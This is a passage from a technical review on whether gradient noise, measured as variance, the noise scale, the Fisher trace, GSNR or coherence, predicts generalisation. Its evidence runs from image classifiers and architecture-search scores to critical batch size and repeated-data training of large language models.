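The negative weight decay coefficients show how an average can hide a hyperparameter for which a measure consistently fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) proposed that researchers deliberately look for such failures and judge each measure by its worst result. It argued that a theory of generalisation should work under all the conditions it is meant to cover.

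The experiment used NiN networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It varied three hyperparameters (learning rate, depth and width) and the size of the training set, which ranged from 6,250 to 50,000 images. Each of the 1,000 combinations had ten runs with different random seeds. All runs used SGD with momentum and stopped when the cross-entropy, this time calculated over the entire training set, reached 0.01.

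Each test compares two combinations that differ in one respect, such as networks with two blocks of layers and otherwise identical networks with three. Each combination has ten runs, and pairing every run of one with every run of the other gives 100 comparisons. The sign error is the share of comparisons in which the network with the smaller gap has the larger value of the measure. It is 0 for a perfect measure and about 0.5 for random guessing. The robust sign error is the highest sign error over all the tests.

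Some networks have such similar generalisation gaps that which one looks better depends on the random sample of test images. The study therefore gave more weight to clear differences and discarded unclear ones. With 10,000 test images, its rule removes pairs whose gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points. Only 328 of the 4,000 tests for width remained, because width hardly affected the gap.

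The study evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Every measure ranked all the remaining pairs the wrong way round in at least one test. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but all of them predicted the effects of depth and width poorly. All the networks had stopped at the same training loss, so matching the loss isn't enough to make a measure reliable.

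The 24 measures covered the number of weights, the margin by which the network prefers the correct class, several measures of weight size, and flatness, but not gradient noise. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about gradient variance. Gradient variance would probably fail too, since the flatness measures that had beaten it in 2019 all failed.

The standard is severe because a single failure among thousands of tests gives a measure the worst possible score. That is reasonable for a theory meant to explain generalisation, but someone choosing between a few networks would care more about how often a measure fails and for which hyperparameters. Nakai and colleagues used the same sign error to measure this. For NiN on corrupted images, many measures were no better than chance when the networks differed in learning rate, but more were reliable when they differed in weight decay.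 On clean images, gradient variance failed often when the networks differed in weight decay. Its coefficient of −0.228 corresponds to ranking about 61% of pairs wrongly.

### Changes that should make no difference

Small changes to the training procedure often have little effect on a network's test error, so a measure that predicts it well shouldn't change much either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if it does. Their main example is the path norm, which is calculated by multiplying the squared weights along each route from input to output and adding up the products.

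In one experiment, ResNet-50, a large image classifier, was trained on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and rose and fell as the training set grew. When Adam's learning rate was reduced to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error was similar in all three cases.

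A second test tracked the path norm after the network had learned to classify every training image correctly. The path norm slowly declined with SGD, which reached this point after about 27 epochs, but kept rising with Adam, which took about 114. The test error remained on a similar scale throughout, so these changes in the path norm were largely unrelated to generalisation.

Other tests varied the difficulty of the data. As Zhang and Louis replaced more of the labels with wrong ones, the path norm rose or fell depending on Adam's learning rate. A measure that combines the size of the weights with their tolerance of random noise was less sensitive to the training procedure, but it had nearly the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the networks' test errors on these datasets were very different.

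Zhang and Louis name measures based on margins, tolerance of noise, and the size and number of the weights. They don't include gradient noise, but some of their tests have a predictable outcome for gradient variance. If training continues after the network classifies every image correctly, the cross-entropy keeps falling and the gradient variance falls with it, even if the test error stays the same. Gradient variance should therefore fail the second test unless the researcher compares networks at equal loss.

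Gradient variance can also differ between networks with exactly the same training loss and generalisation gap, so matching the loss wouldn't remove this problem. Normalisation layers can make a network's outputs independent of the overall scale of its weights. For such networks, Zhang and Louis proved that two training procedures can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. One keeps the learning rate and weight decay constant, and the other increases the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match. The network with the larger weights has the smaller gradient variance. The gradient noise scale tr(C)/‖G‖² avoids this problem, because the variance and the squared length of the full gradient shrink by the same factor.

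## Can gradient noise early in training predict the result?

Measuring gradient noise early could avoid most of the training, while measuring it on a finished network can only replace a labelled test set. Suppose a researcher wants to compare 100 settings by training a network on each for 200 epochs, which takes 20,000 epochs in total. If gradient noise reliably predicted the result after 5 epochs, the researcher could drop 90 networks at that point and finish training only the other ten, for a total of 2,450 epochs.

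The generalisation gap is harder to predict early in training, because most of it has yet to appear after a few epochs and later changes, such as a cut in the learning rate, can still affect it. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, gradient variance after one epoch had almost no correlation with the final gap, perhaps partly because networks learn at different speeds. To be useful, an early measurement must also improve on predictions made from the learning rate, batch size and number of weights, which the researcher already knows.

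### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the learning rate η and batch size B used early in training limit how large the curvature and gradient variance can become later. They start from Wu and colleagues' stability condition for a single weight, but apply it during training instead of at the final solution. In their model, curvature grows until SGD is only just stable in the steepest direction, which is the break-even point. Any further growth would make SGD unstable and push the weights towards flatter regions. They also assume that gradient variance in the steepest direction is proportional to the curvature, so the variance stops growing too.

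For example, suppose the standard deviation of the examples' curvatures is always three times their mean. With η = 0.1, the condition allows a mean curvature of up to 10.5 for batches of 10 and 18.3 for batches of 100. With η = 0.01, both limits are ten times higher. Training with noisier updates should therefore reach the break-even point sooner and at a lower curvature.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by tracking the covariance of the gradients in image classifiers, a network that rates film reviews, and BERT, a language model that they trained further to judge how two sentences are related. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the peak of the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 211 to 26 and the peak gradient variance in the noisiest direction from 3.30 to 0.68. Both peaks came early, at around 60% training accuracy. The network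 with the lower learning rate had more variance in this direction even at the same training accuracy, so slower learning doesn't explain the difference.

Smaller batches had a similar effect. The total gradient variance peaked at 5.56 when the network trained with batches of 10 and at 10.86 with batches of 100. The researchers used batches of 128 for both measurements, so the values are comparable. The peak variance was about half as large with the smaller batches, but each batch had a tenth as many examples, so the minibatch noise at the peak was still about five times larger. Noisier updates therefore went with lower gradient variance, as in the test by Jiang and colleagues.

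The theory is only approximate. The peak curvatures of 26 and 211 are slightly above 20 and 200, the highest values at which even full-batch gradient descent should be stable. The main runs kept the learning rate constant, so they can't show that its early value is what matters. The study also didn't test whether a lower peak leads to better generalisation.

### The Fisher trace

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) linked gradient noise early in training to generalisation. They measured the trace of the Fisher matrix, tr(F), which is the average squared length of per-example gradients computed with labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities.

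When labels are drawn from the network's predicted probabilities, the gradients for any one image average to zero. The Fisher trace is therefore the variance the gradients would have if those probabilities were exactly right. With the correct labels, the average squared length of the gradient is tr(C) + ‖G‖². This is similar to the Fisher trace at the start of training. For example, if a network gives ten classes equal probabilities, the squared length of the gradient with respect to its outputs is 0.9 whatever the label. As the network becomes confident and accurate, tr(C) + ‖G‖² shrinks faster than the Fisher trace.

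The researchers trained ResNets on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three learning rates for each dataset. They measured the Fisher trace when the training loss first fell to a set value, after 2 to 7 epochs. Comparing networks at the same loss, rather than after one epoch, removes much of the effect of differences in learning speed. A higher early trace was associated with lower final test accuracy, and varying the batch size on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave similar results. But with only three learning rates per dataset, the learning rate alone would have ranked the networks just as well. The experiment doesn't show that the trace could help to choose between networks with the same settings or between different architectures.

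The stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the trace directly. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks with learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, which made the trace rise sharply early on and reduced test accuracy. They then added a Fisher penalty to the loss. This penalty is the squared length of a batch gradient computed with labels drawn from the network's predictions. The table compares its test accuracies with those of an ordinary gradient penalty, which uses the correct labels and resembles SGD's implicit penalty.

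| Network and images | Best learning rate | Small learning rate | Small, with ordinary penalty | Small, with Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 52.57% | 56.44% | 56.73% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 36.86% | 47.35% | 49.87% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 71.32% | 75.73% | 79.66% |

The Fisher penalty more than made up for the poor learning rate in all three cases. With the best learning rate and data augmentation, the penalty's effect on five networks ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 5.3.

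A short delay before applying the penalty sometimes helped, but when the penalty started late, the network no longer caught up with one trained at the best learning rate. In another experiment, the researchers trained two ResNets for 20 epochs, one with settings that kept the trace low and one with settings that let it rise. They then continued training each network eight times, always with the settings that let the trace rise. The runs that continued from the low-trace network tended to end in flatter solutions. This suggests that the early phase has a lasting effect, but the comparison rests on only two starting networks.

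The penalty seems to work partly by discouraging memorisation. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training labels with random ones, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. Images with wrong labels had larger gradients, and the penalty slowed learning on them more than on the rest. Drawing the penalty's labels uniformly at random worked almost as well (58.5%), so the exact Fisher trace may not be essential. All the experiments used image classifiers.

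### How much of a training step carries over to new data?

The Fisher trace measures only the size of the noise. *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares the noise with the signal and derives how much of the improvement from one training step should carry over to new data.

Let g be the gradient of the expected loss. The average gradient over N training examples is g + e, where e is a random error with covariance C/N. The average gradient over an equally large test set is g + e′, with an independent error e′. Gradient descent changes the weights by −η(g + e). If η is small, the fall in either loss is η times the dot product of g + e with that loss's own gradient. The average falls are

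training loss: η(‖g‖² + tr(C)/N)

test loss: η‖g‖²

The training loss has the extra term because e is multiplied by itself, whereas the product of e and e′ averages to zero. The share of the training improvement that carries over is therefore

R = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + tr(C)/N) = 1 / (1 + (tr(C)/‖g‖²)/N)

Since tr(C)/‖g‖² is the gradient noise scale, R depends only on the ratio of the noise scale to the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and a noise scale of 128, 99.7% of the improvement carries over. If the noise scale is 50,000, only half does.

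Liu and colleagues write the result in terms of the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) of each weight, rⱼ, which is the squared mean of the weight's gradient divided by its variance:

R = 1 − (1/N) Σ Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/N)

Wⱼ is the share of the fall in training loss that comes from updating weight j. If every weight has a GSNR of 0.001 and there are 1,000 examples, R is one half. A weight with a low GSNR has little effect on R if updating it contributes little to the fall in training loss, so a plain average of GSNR over all the weights can be misleading.

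The derivation assumes very small steps and gradients computed over the whole training set. It also assumes that training and test gradients have the same distribution. This is true at the start of training, because the initial weights don't depend on the training examples, but becomes less accurate as the network fits them.

To test the formula, the researchers trained small networks on handwritten digits, varying the number of training examples from 1,000 to 15,000, the share of random labels from 0 to 50%, and the network's width. For each combination, they drew ten training sets and compared the measured share R with the formula's prediction. The two agreed closely early in training and less closely later, but they remained strongly correlated even after 2,500 epochs.

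This confirms the formula for individual steps but doesn't test early prediction, because the researchers measured both quantities at the same point in training. The final gap in loss is the sum, over all steps, of (1 − R) times the fall in training loss. An early value of R can predict the final gap only if later values follow the same ranking. The gradient noise scale usually grows during training, so less of the fall in training loss at later steps tends to carry over to test loss.

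On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the average GSNR rose early in training when the labels were real and stayed low when they were random. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to the network learning useful features. In a two-layer network trained to multiply two numbers, the GSNR of the second layer rose when both layers could learn but fell when they froze the first layer.

More recent work has used GSNR mainly to diagnose training problems. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* examines a small network that decides how much weight to give each synthetic training image. This network's GSNR was about a tenth of the image classifier's, and larger batches raised it. Combining larger batches with more informative inputs improved the classifier's accuracy, but neither change helped much alone. The study measures the GSNR of minibatch updates, which rises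 with batch size even if the per-example gradients stay the same. This measure therefore reflects the quality of the updates and does not show whether one network will have a smaller generalisation gap than another.

### Coherent gradients

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) gives a more intuitive reason why agreement between per-example gradients should help. Suppose four examples each have a gradient with two components of length 1, one in a direction that all four share and one in a direction unique to that example. When the gradients are averaged, the shared component keeps its length of 1, but each unique component shrinks to 1/4. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights mainly in the direction that helps all four examples. Removing one example would hardly change this movement, so the result shouldn't depend much on the particular training set and should work on similar new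 examples. Without a shared direction, the network has to fit each example separately, which amounts to memorising it.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measure this agreement by the coherence

α = ‖G‖² / (‖G‖² + tr(C))

The coherence α equals 1/(1 + the gradient noise scale), so the two contain the same information. Multiplying α by the number of examples in the sample gives the average number of examples helped by a step that helps one of them, counting that one. For the four examples above, ‖G‖² is 1.25 and tr(C) is 0.75, so α is 0.625 and a step that helps one example helps 2.5 on average.

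One study trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on images of random noise, and measured coherence on 50,000 examples. With real images, each example helped about 40 at the peak, which corresponds to a noise scale of about 1,250. With random images, each example usually helped fewer than five. Both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but only the one trained on real images could classify new images. Real images that the network learned early had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap than those it learned late.

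Chatterjee also changed the training method to suppress directions that only a few examples support. He trained small networks on handwritten digits with some labels shuffled and, for each weight, clipped the highest and lowest per-example gradients in every batch of 100. When he clipped at least two at each end, training accuracy no longer rose above the share of correct labels, so the networks had largely stopped memorising the wrong labels.

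Per-example clipping takes too much computation for large networks, so Chatterjee and Zielinski took the median of three batch gradients for each weight instead of their average. When half the ImageNet training images were noise, the median reduced the generalisation gap from 77.1 to 25.9 percentage points, mainly because the network no longer fitted the noise. Training accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%, which implies that test accuracy was about 23% with the average and at most 24% with the median. On real images, the gap fell from 47.2 to 43.3 points with almost the same training accuracy, which is better evidence of a benefit.

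Coherence doesn't always separate real from random data. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, each random image also helped about 40 others when coherence peaked. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that the first layer had almost no coherence on random images, but the later layers had enough to hide this in the network's average. *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All*, Chatterjee's 2020 study of how coherence changes during training, had already concluded that the connection with generalisation "is complicated", as quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022).

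Another difficulty is that a single early measurement of coherence could reflect how far training has progressed more than how well the network will generalise. In the first few steps, coherence can be very high even for random data, because all the examples push the network away from a poor starting point. It then typically falls, rises to a peak and falls again, with both real and random data. Chatterjee and Zielinski's upper bound on the generalisation gap does give more weight to coherence early in training, but they call the bound extremely loose.

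Telling real data from random data is also much easier than what researchers usually need to do, which is to rank networks trained on the same data with different settings. Gradient agreement can reveal whether the data contain a pattern to learn, but the comparison between real and random data doesn't show that it can rank such networks.

### Scores for untrained networks

Researchers who search for good architectures have gone further and tried to rank networks before any training. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that such a score often takes less than five seconds per network. A well-known example is ZiCo, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *ZiCo*. It uses gradients from two batches at the initial weights:

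ZiCo = Σ over layers of ln( Σ over weights of mean|gradient| / standard deviation of |gradient| )

If a weight's gradient has size 3 in one batch and 1 in another, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 2. If the sizes are 2.1 and 1.9, the ratio is 20. A higher ratio is supposed to indicate a better network.

The ZiCo paper tested its score on a public collection of 15,625 architectures with known test accuracies. The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and test accuracy.

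| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiCo | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Number of weights | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gradient length | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Fisher-based score | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

On CIFAR-10, ZiCo ranked 80.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.5% for counting the weights. Its advantage was larger on another collection, where τ was 0.46 for ZiCo and 0.31 for the number of weights. In a search for an ImageNet classifier with a fixed limit on computation, using ZiCo led to a network with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 63.5% when using the number of weights.

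These results are useful for choosing an architecture, but they are weak evidence that gradient noise predicts generalisation. ZiCo adds up ratios over all the weights in a layer, so it tends to be higher for larger networks even if their gradients are no less noisy. Doubling the number of weights in every layer of a 20-layer network while keeping the average ratio the same adds 20 × ln 2, or about 14, to the score. Some of ZiCo's success may therefore come from measuring network size.

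Li and colleagues computed the score with two to ten batches, and its correlation with accuracy was highest with two. This raises another doubt, because more batches should give a more accurate estimate of the signal and the noise. If the score worked by measuring them, the correlation should have increased with the number of batches.

ZiCo also predicts test accuracy, not the generalisation gap. A score that only tracks how well networks will fit their training data can still rank them correctly by test accuracy, even if the higher-ranked networks have larger gaps. Li and colleagues support the link to generalisation with a theorem and an experiment in which lower gradient variation was associated with lower test loss. But the experiment lasted one epoch with a learning rate of 0.00000001, so the networks had hardly begun to learn.

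Later work has tried to correct or supplement these scores. *ZiCo-BC* (2023) adds a bias correction to ZiCo and applies it to other vision tasks. *AZ-NAS* (2024) combines several scores, and cites a 2023 method by Sun and colleagues that uses GSNR to rank untrained networks. The 2023 survey warns that such scores can be unreliable, especially when the range of architectures is large, and recommends combining them with other methods. *ZAPS* (2026) points out that a careless combination counts the same information several times. It selects scores that don't duplicate one another, adds a description of each architecture, and trains some of the candidates, using their results to learn to predict the accuracy of the rest.

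## What does gradient noise predict for large language models?

Most of the networks discussed so far trained on the same examples many times. A large language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and developers often have so much text that the model sees most of it only once. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that developers trained most early large language models for a single epoch, when studies warned that repeated text encouraged memorisation and harmed generalisation. With one pass through the data, the training loss is nearly an estimate of the test loss, so the generalisation gap almost vanishes and the question becomes what else gradient noise might predict.

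### Training on text the model has never seen

A model's weights can't depend on a batch of text it hasn't trained on. The loss on that batch, computed just before the update, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text, provided the same passages don't appear elsewhere in the data. Memorising a batch doesn't lower this training loss, because the next batch is always new.

A language model's loss can be slightly higher on new text than on its training text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived an upper limit on this gap for models whose size grows in proportion to their data. Its three components are the number of weights per token, how widely the loss varies, and the error from compressing the weights to a fixed number of bits; gradient variance isn't one of them. The limit falls as models grow, so larger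 models should have smaller gaps.

The second hypothesis therefore has almost no generalisation gap to predict in one-pass training. Researchers can still test a modified form of the first hypothesis, that noisier updates lead to a lower loss on new text. One theoretical reason for doubt is that SGD's implicit penalty on gradient variance disappears when the batches are independent draws, as they are in one-pass training.

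### Fresh and repeated data compared

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained the same networks in one pass and with repeated data. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and another image classifier on ImageNet. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a large collection of web text. For repeated training, they limited the data to 50,000 CIFAR-5m images, 128,000 ImageNet images and about 100 million C4 tokens. ImageNet is too small for true one-pass training, so they approximated it with ten epochs of randomly altered images.

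When the training data was repeated, the test loss fell faster at first with large batches than with small ones, but levelled off at a higher value. When the data was fresh, networks trained with larger batches had a lower test loss after any given number of updates.

Comparing models after the same number of updates favours large batches, though, because after 1,000 updates a model with batches of 512 has seen eight times as much text as one with batches of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images instead, larger batches did worse on both fresh and repeated data. So the experiment is good evidence that noise has no hidden benefit in one-pass training, but it doesn't show that large batches make better use of a given amount of text.

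They also checked whether noise leads to a different kind of solution. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 updates, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 at the same learning rate. The loss dropped sharply, then followed a time-shifted copy of the curve for a model that had used batches of 512 from the start. Switching from large to small batches raised the loss, which then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

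The models' predictions also converged. Vyas and colleagues measured the distance between two models as half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities. If one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. Soon after the switch to large batches, the distance between the switched model and a large-batch model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two independently trained large-batch models.

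They conclude that SGD with fresh data takes noisy steps along the path of noise-free gradient descent, which they call the "golden path". For a quadratic loss with noise of constant size, they prove that noise doesn't change the average path and only adds to the loss. A little weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even with fresh data. Regularisation can therefore help in one-pass training, so the absence of a generalisation gap doesn't fully explain why the noise didn't help.

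### The trade-off between steps and examples

Noise still makes each update less effective, and the gradient noise scale predicts by how much. McCandlish and colleagues start from the expected loss after one step of SGD:

L − η‖G‖² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HC)/B)

The noise appears only in the last term, which limits how large a step is worth taking. With the best possible learning rate, the loss falls by

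(largest possible fall) / (1 + 𝓑/B)

where 𝓑 is the curvature-weighted noise scale, tr(HC)/(GᵀHG). For a noise scale of 128, a batch of 32 achieves 20% of the largest possible fall, a batch of 128 achieves 50%, and a batch of 1,024 achieves 89%. Going from 32 to 128 multiplies the cost by four and the progress by 2.5. Going from 128 to 1,024 multiplies the cost by eight and doesn't even double the progress.

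Over a whole run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a chosen loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min, where E_min is the number of examples needed with very small batches and S_min is the number of steps needed with very large ones. A model that needs at least 10 million examples and at least 10,000 steps would have a critical batch size of 1,000.

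| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. The formula fitted most of the experiments well, and the noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within a factor of about ten. For an LSTM, an older type of language model, the average noise scale was about 150,000 tokens and the critical batch size was about 100,000. The match was worse in other cases, such as a network that compresses and reconstructs images, where the average noise scale was 2 images and the critical batch size was 40.

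All of this concerns the training loss. In a small additional test on three sets of images (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), McCandlish and colleagues measured how many steps and examples each batch size needed to reach a given performance on test images. Early in training, the critical batch size was the same as for the training loss, but at the very end it was slightly lower for all three sets. A lower critical batch size means that training starts to waste examples at a smaller batch size, so the drop could be a faint sign that noise helps generalisation once the networks begin to overfit. They left this possibility for others to investigate.

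### How the noise scale grows

The gradient noise scale usually rises during training, because ‖G‖² shrinks as the model improves while the gradient variance changes less. For the LSTM, it was about 1,000 tokens early in training, less than a hundredth of its average over the run. Larger LSTMs had a higher noise scale after training on the same amount of text, but only because they had reached a lower loss. At equal loss, model size hardly affected the noise scale. Aach and colleagues found the same for transformers with between 22 million and 1 billion weights.

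The variance itself may grow too. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured gradient noise in three models from OLMo, a family of open language models, after moving their weights random distances from the starting point. The noise increased with distance, even though the models had learned nothing. The noise may change differently when weights move along a training path, but the result suggests that some of the growth has little to do with how well a model performs.

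The noise scale is awkward to use as a predictor. Among models of different sizes trained on the same text, those with a higher noise scale tend to have a lower loss. But a learning rate that is too small also raises the noise scale, and goes with a higher loss. In one set of runs by Aach and colleagues, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by almost a factor of ten.

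### Direct measurements of the critical batch size

Newer studies measure the critical batch size of language models directly. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on C4 and counted the steps needed to reach a target validation loss at each batch size. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the batch size at which training needs 20% more text than it would with an efficient small batch.

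When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of the number of weights. With the amount of text fixed, the exponent was only 0.087, so a model 14 times larger had a critical batch size about 26% larger. The critical batch size therefore depends far more on the amount of text than on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the resulting critical batch size as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for D tokens of training text, which is about 1.1 million for 10 billion tokens and 3.4 million for 100 billion.

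Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured how the critical batch size changes during training in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained each copy on 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. For both models, it started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.

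The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. It followed a similar curve for the smaller model, but not for the larger one. Merrill and colleagues conclude that it isn't a reliable substitute for measuring the critical batch size, and point to two assumptions behind it that don't hold for language models. It assumes that training uses SGD, whereas these models are trained with a form of Adam, and that the loss has the same curvature in every direction.

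Some of the mismatch may come from the definition. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that a large-batch run could waste much of the 2 billion tokens and still finish with a loss within 0.01 of a small-batch run's. But Aach and colleagues, using the 20% definition, also found that the noise scale was too low for models that generate text or images, and too high for image classifiers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition about where larger batches stop helping, not as an exact estimate, which seems fair.

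### Small batches and the same amount of text

If gradient noise only reduces the progress made by each update, small batches should perform as well as large ones on the same text, because they make more updates. But earlier experiments often found that very small batches did worse. Marek and colleagues traced at least one of these results to a setting in Adam (*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*).

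Adam's running average of squared gradients commonly retains 95% of its old value at each update, so the influence of any one gradient halves after about 13.5 updates. With batches of 512 sequences, that is about 6,900 sequences, but with a batch of one it is only 13.5, which makes the average very noisy. Retaining 99.99% with a batch of one restores the span to about 6,900 sequences. When Marek and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with this correction, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256.

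They then trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, tuning four optimisers at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. All four did best with the smallest batches. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, Adam with a batch of one beat a standard recipe with batches of 512, but they hadn't tuned the recipe's learning rate. For GPT-2, where they did tune it, the two batch sizes reached about the same loss.

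Marek and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't rely on gradient noise, which is that large batches need large steps, and these are harder to tune because they depend on the shape of the loss far from the current weights. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, increasing the batch size sixteenfold partway through training made the loss worse, but keeping small-batch updates in only the steepest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the damage. Doing the same in random directions barely helped. Much of the harm from large batches therefore seems to come from poor progress in a few steep directions.

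### Does noise track performance on new text?

Two other one-pass experiments suggest that η/B is a weak predictor of the final loss, as long as the learning rate suits the batch size. *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates* trained GPT-2-sized models on 46 million tokens with batches of 8 to 64. The best learning rate was 0.01 for batches of 8 and 0.005 for the rest, so η/B was 16 times higher for the smallest batches than for the largest, but every model had a final validation loss of about 4.0. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best loss differed by less than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens.

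Merrill and colleagues trained three 1-billion-weight models on 608 billion tokens, one with batches of 1,024 documents, one with batches of 4,096, and one with batches that grew from 1,024 to 4,096 as the critical batch size rose. The table gives results after a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero, and lower is better throughout. The last column is the loss on correct answers to question-answering tests, in bits per byte.

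| Batch size | Training loss | C4 | The Pile | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.5486 | 2.7622 | 2.1471 | 0.9999 |
| Growing | 2.5433 | 2.7597 | 2.1521 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 | 2.5506 | 2.7658 | 2.1586 | 1.0193 |

The growing batch size did best on the training text and on C4, with 43% fewer updates than the smallest batch. But the smallest and noisiest batches did best on the Pile, another collection of text, and on the questions. The small-batch model also did best on the questions before the final stage, when it had the highest training loss of the three. The first hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because each method was run only once and the small-batch model made four times as many updates as the large-batch one. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) found that raising the batch size from 2 million to 6 million tokens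 during training gave better downstream results than a constant 4 million, so less noise late in training doesn't always hurt.

Aach and colleagues found that runs using the best learning rate for their batch size had similar gradient noise scales throughout training, even when the batch sizes differed by a factor of up to 16. Runs with a worse final validation loss had clearly different noise scales, so an unusual noise scale could warn of a badly chosen learning rate. This finding concerns how well the model is learning rather than how well its learning carries over to new text.

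Two studies come closer to testing the second hypothesis, but neither compares the gradient variance of finished models with their generalisation gaps. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), small models that read text in random order often had a higher noise scale than models that read it in a planned order, and their loss eventually got worse in very long training. The differences were smaller at 1 billion weights. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) compared small language models with the same number of weights but different shapes. Models with lower loss tended to have a weaker gradient response, a measure related to the size of the gradients, but this measure didn't reliably rank models of similar shape.

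### Repeated text

The gap returns when developers run out of new text and have to repeat what they have. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for up to about five epochs. Beyond that point, a model can start to overfit.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that batch size matters here. Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights on the same 1 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. Batches of about 64 sequences were best for all three models. For the largest, the validation loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 and 3.124 with batches of 512, so the model trained with smaller batches typically gave the correct next token about 16% more probability.

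Late in training, the model with batches of 512 had the lower training loss but the higher validation loss, so poor fitting doesn't explain the difference. Image classifiers show the same pattern. However, more noise wasn't always better. With batches of 16, the training loss fell further but the validation loss rose. Min attributes this to the extra updates, which eventually led to overfitting.

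The number of updates also complicates the main comparison. The best run with batches of 64 lasted 20 epochs and the best with batches of 512 lasted 8, so the small-batch model made 20 times as many updates. Min describes noise only as the likely cause. Adding structured noise to large-batch training showed some promise but no clear or consistent gain, so the causal claim remains unproven.

Other ways of discouraging memorisation reduced the benefit of small batches, as one would expect if gradient noise also discourages memorisation. The table shows the validation loss of the largest model. The last row adds weight decay on the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back, and uses a single matrix for both.

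| Text in each new epoch | Batches of 64 | Batches of 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches, same order | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Same sequences in new batches | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| New sequences from the same documents | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| The same, with a shared table and weight decay | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

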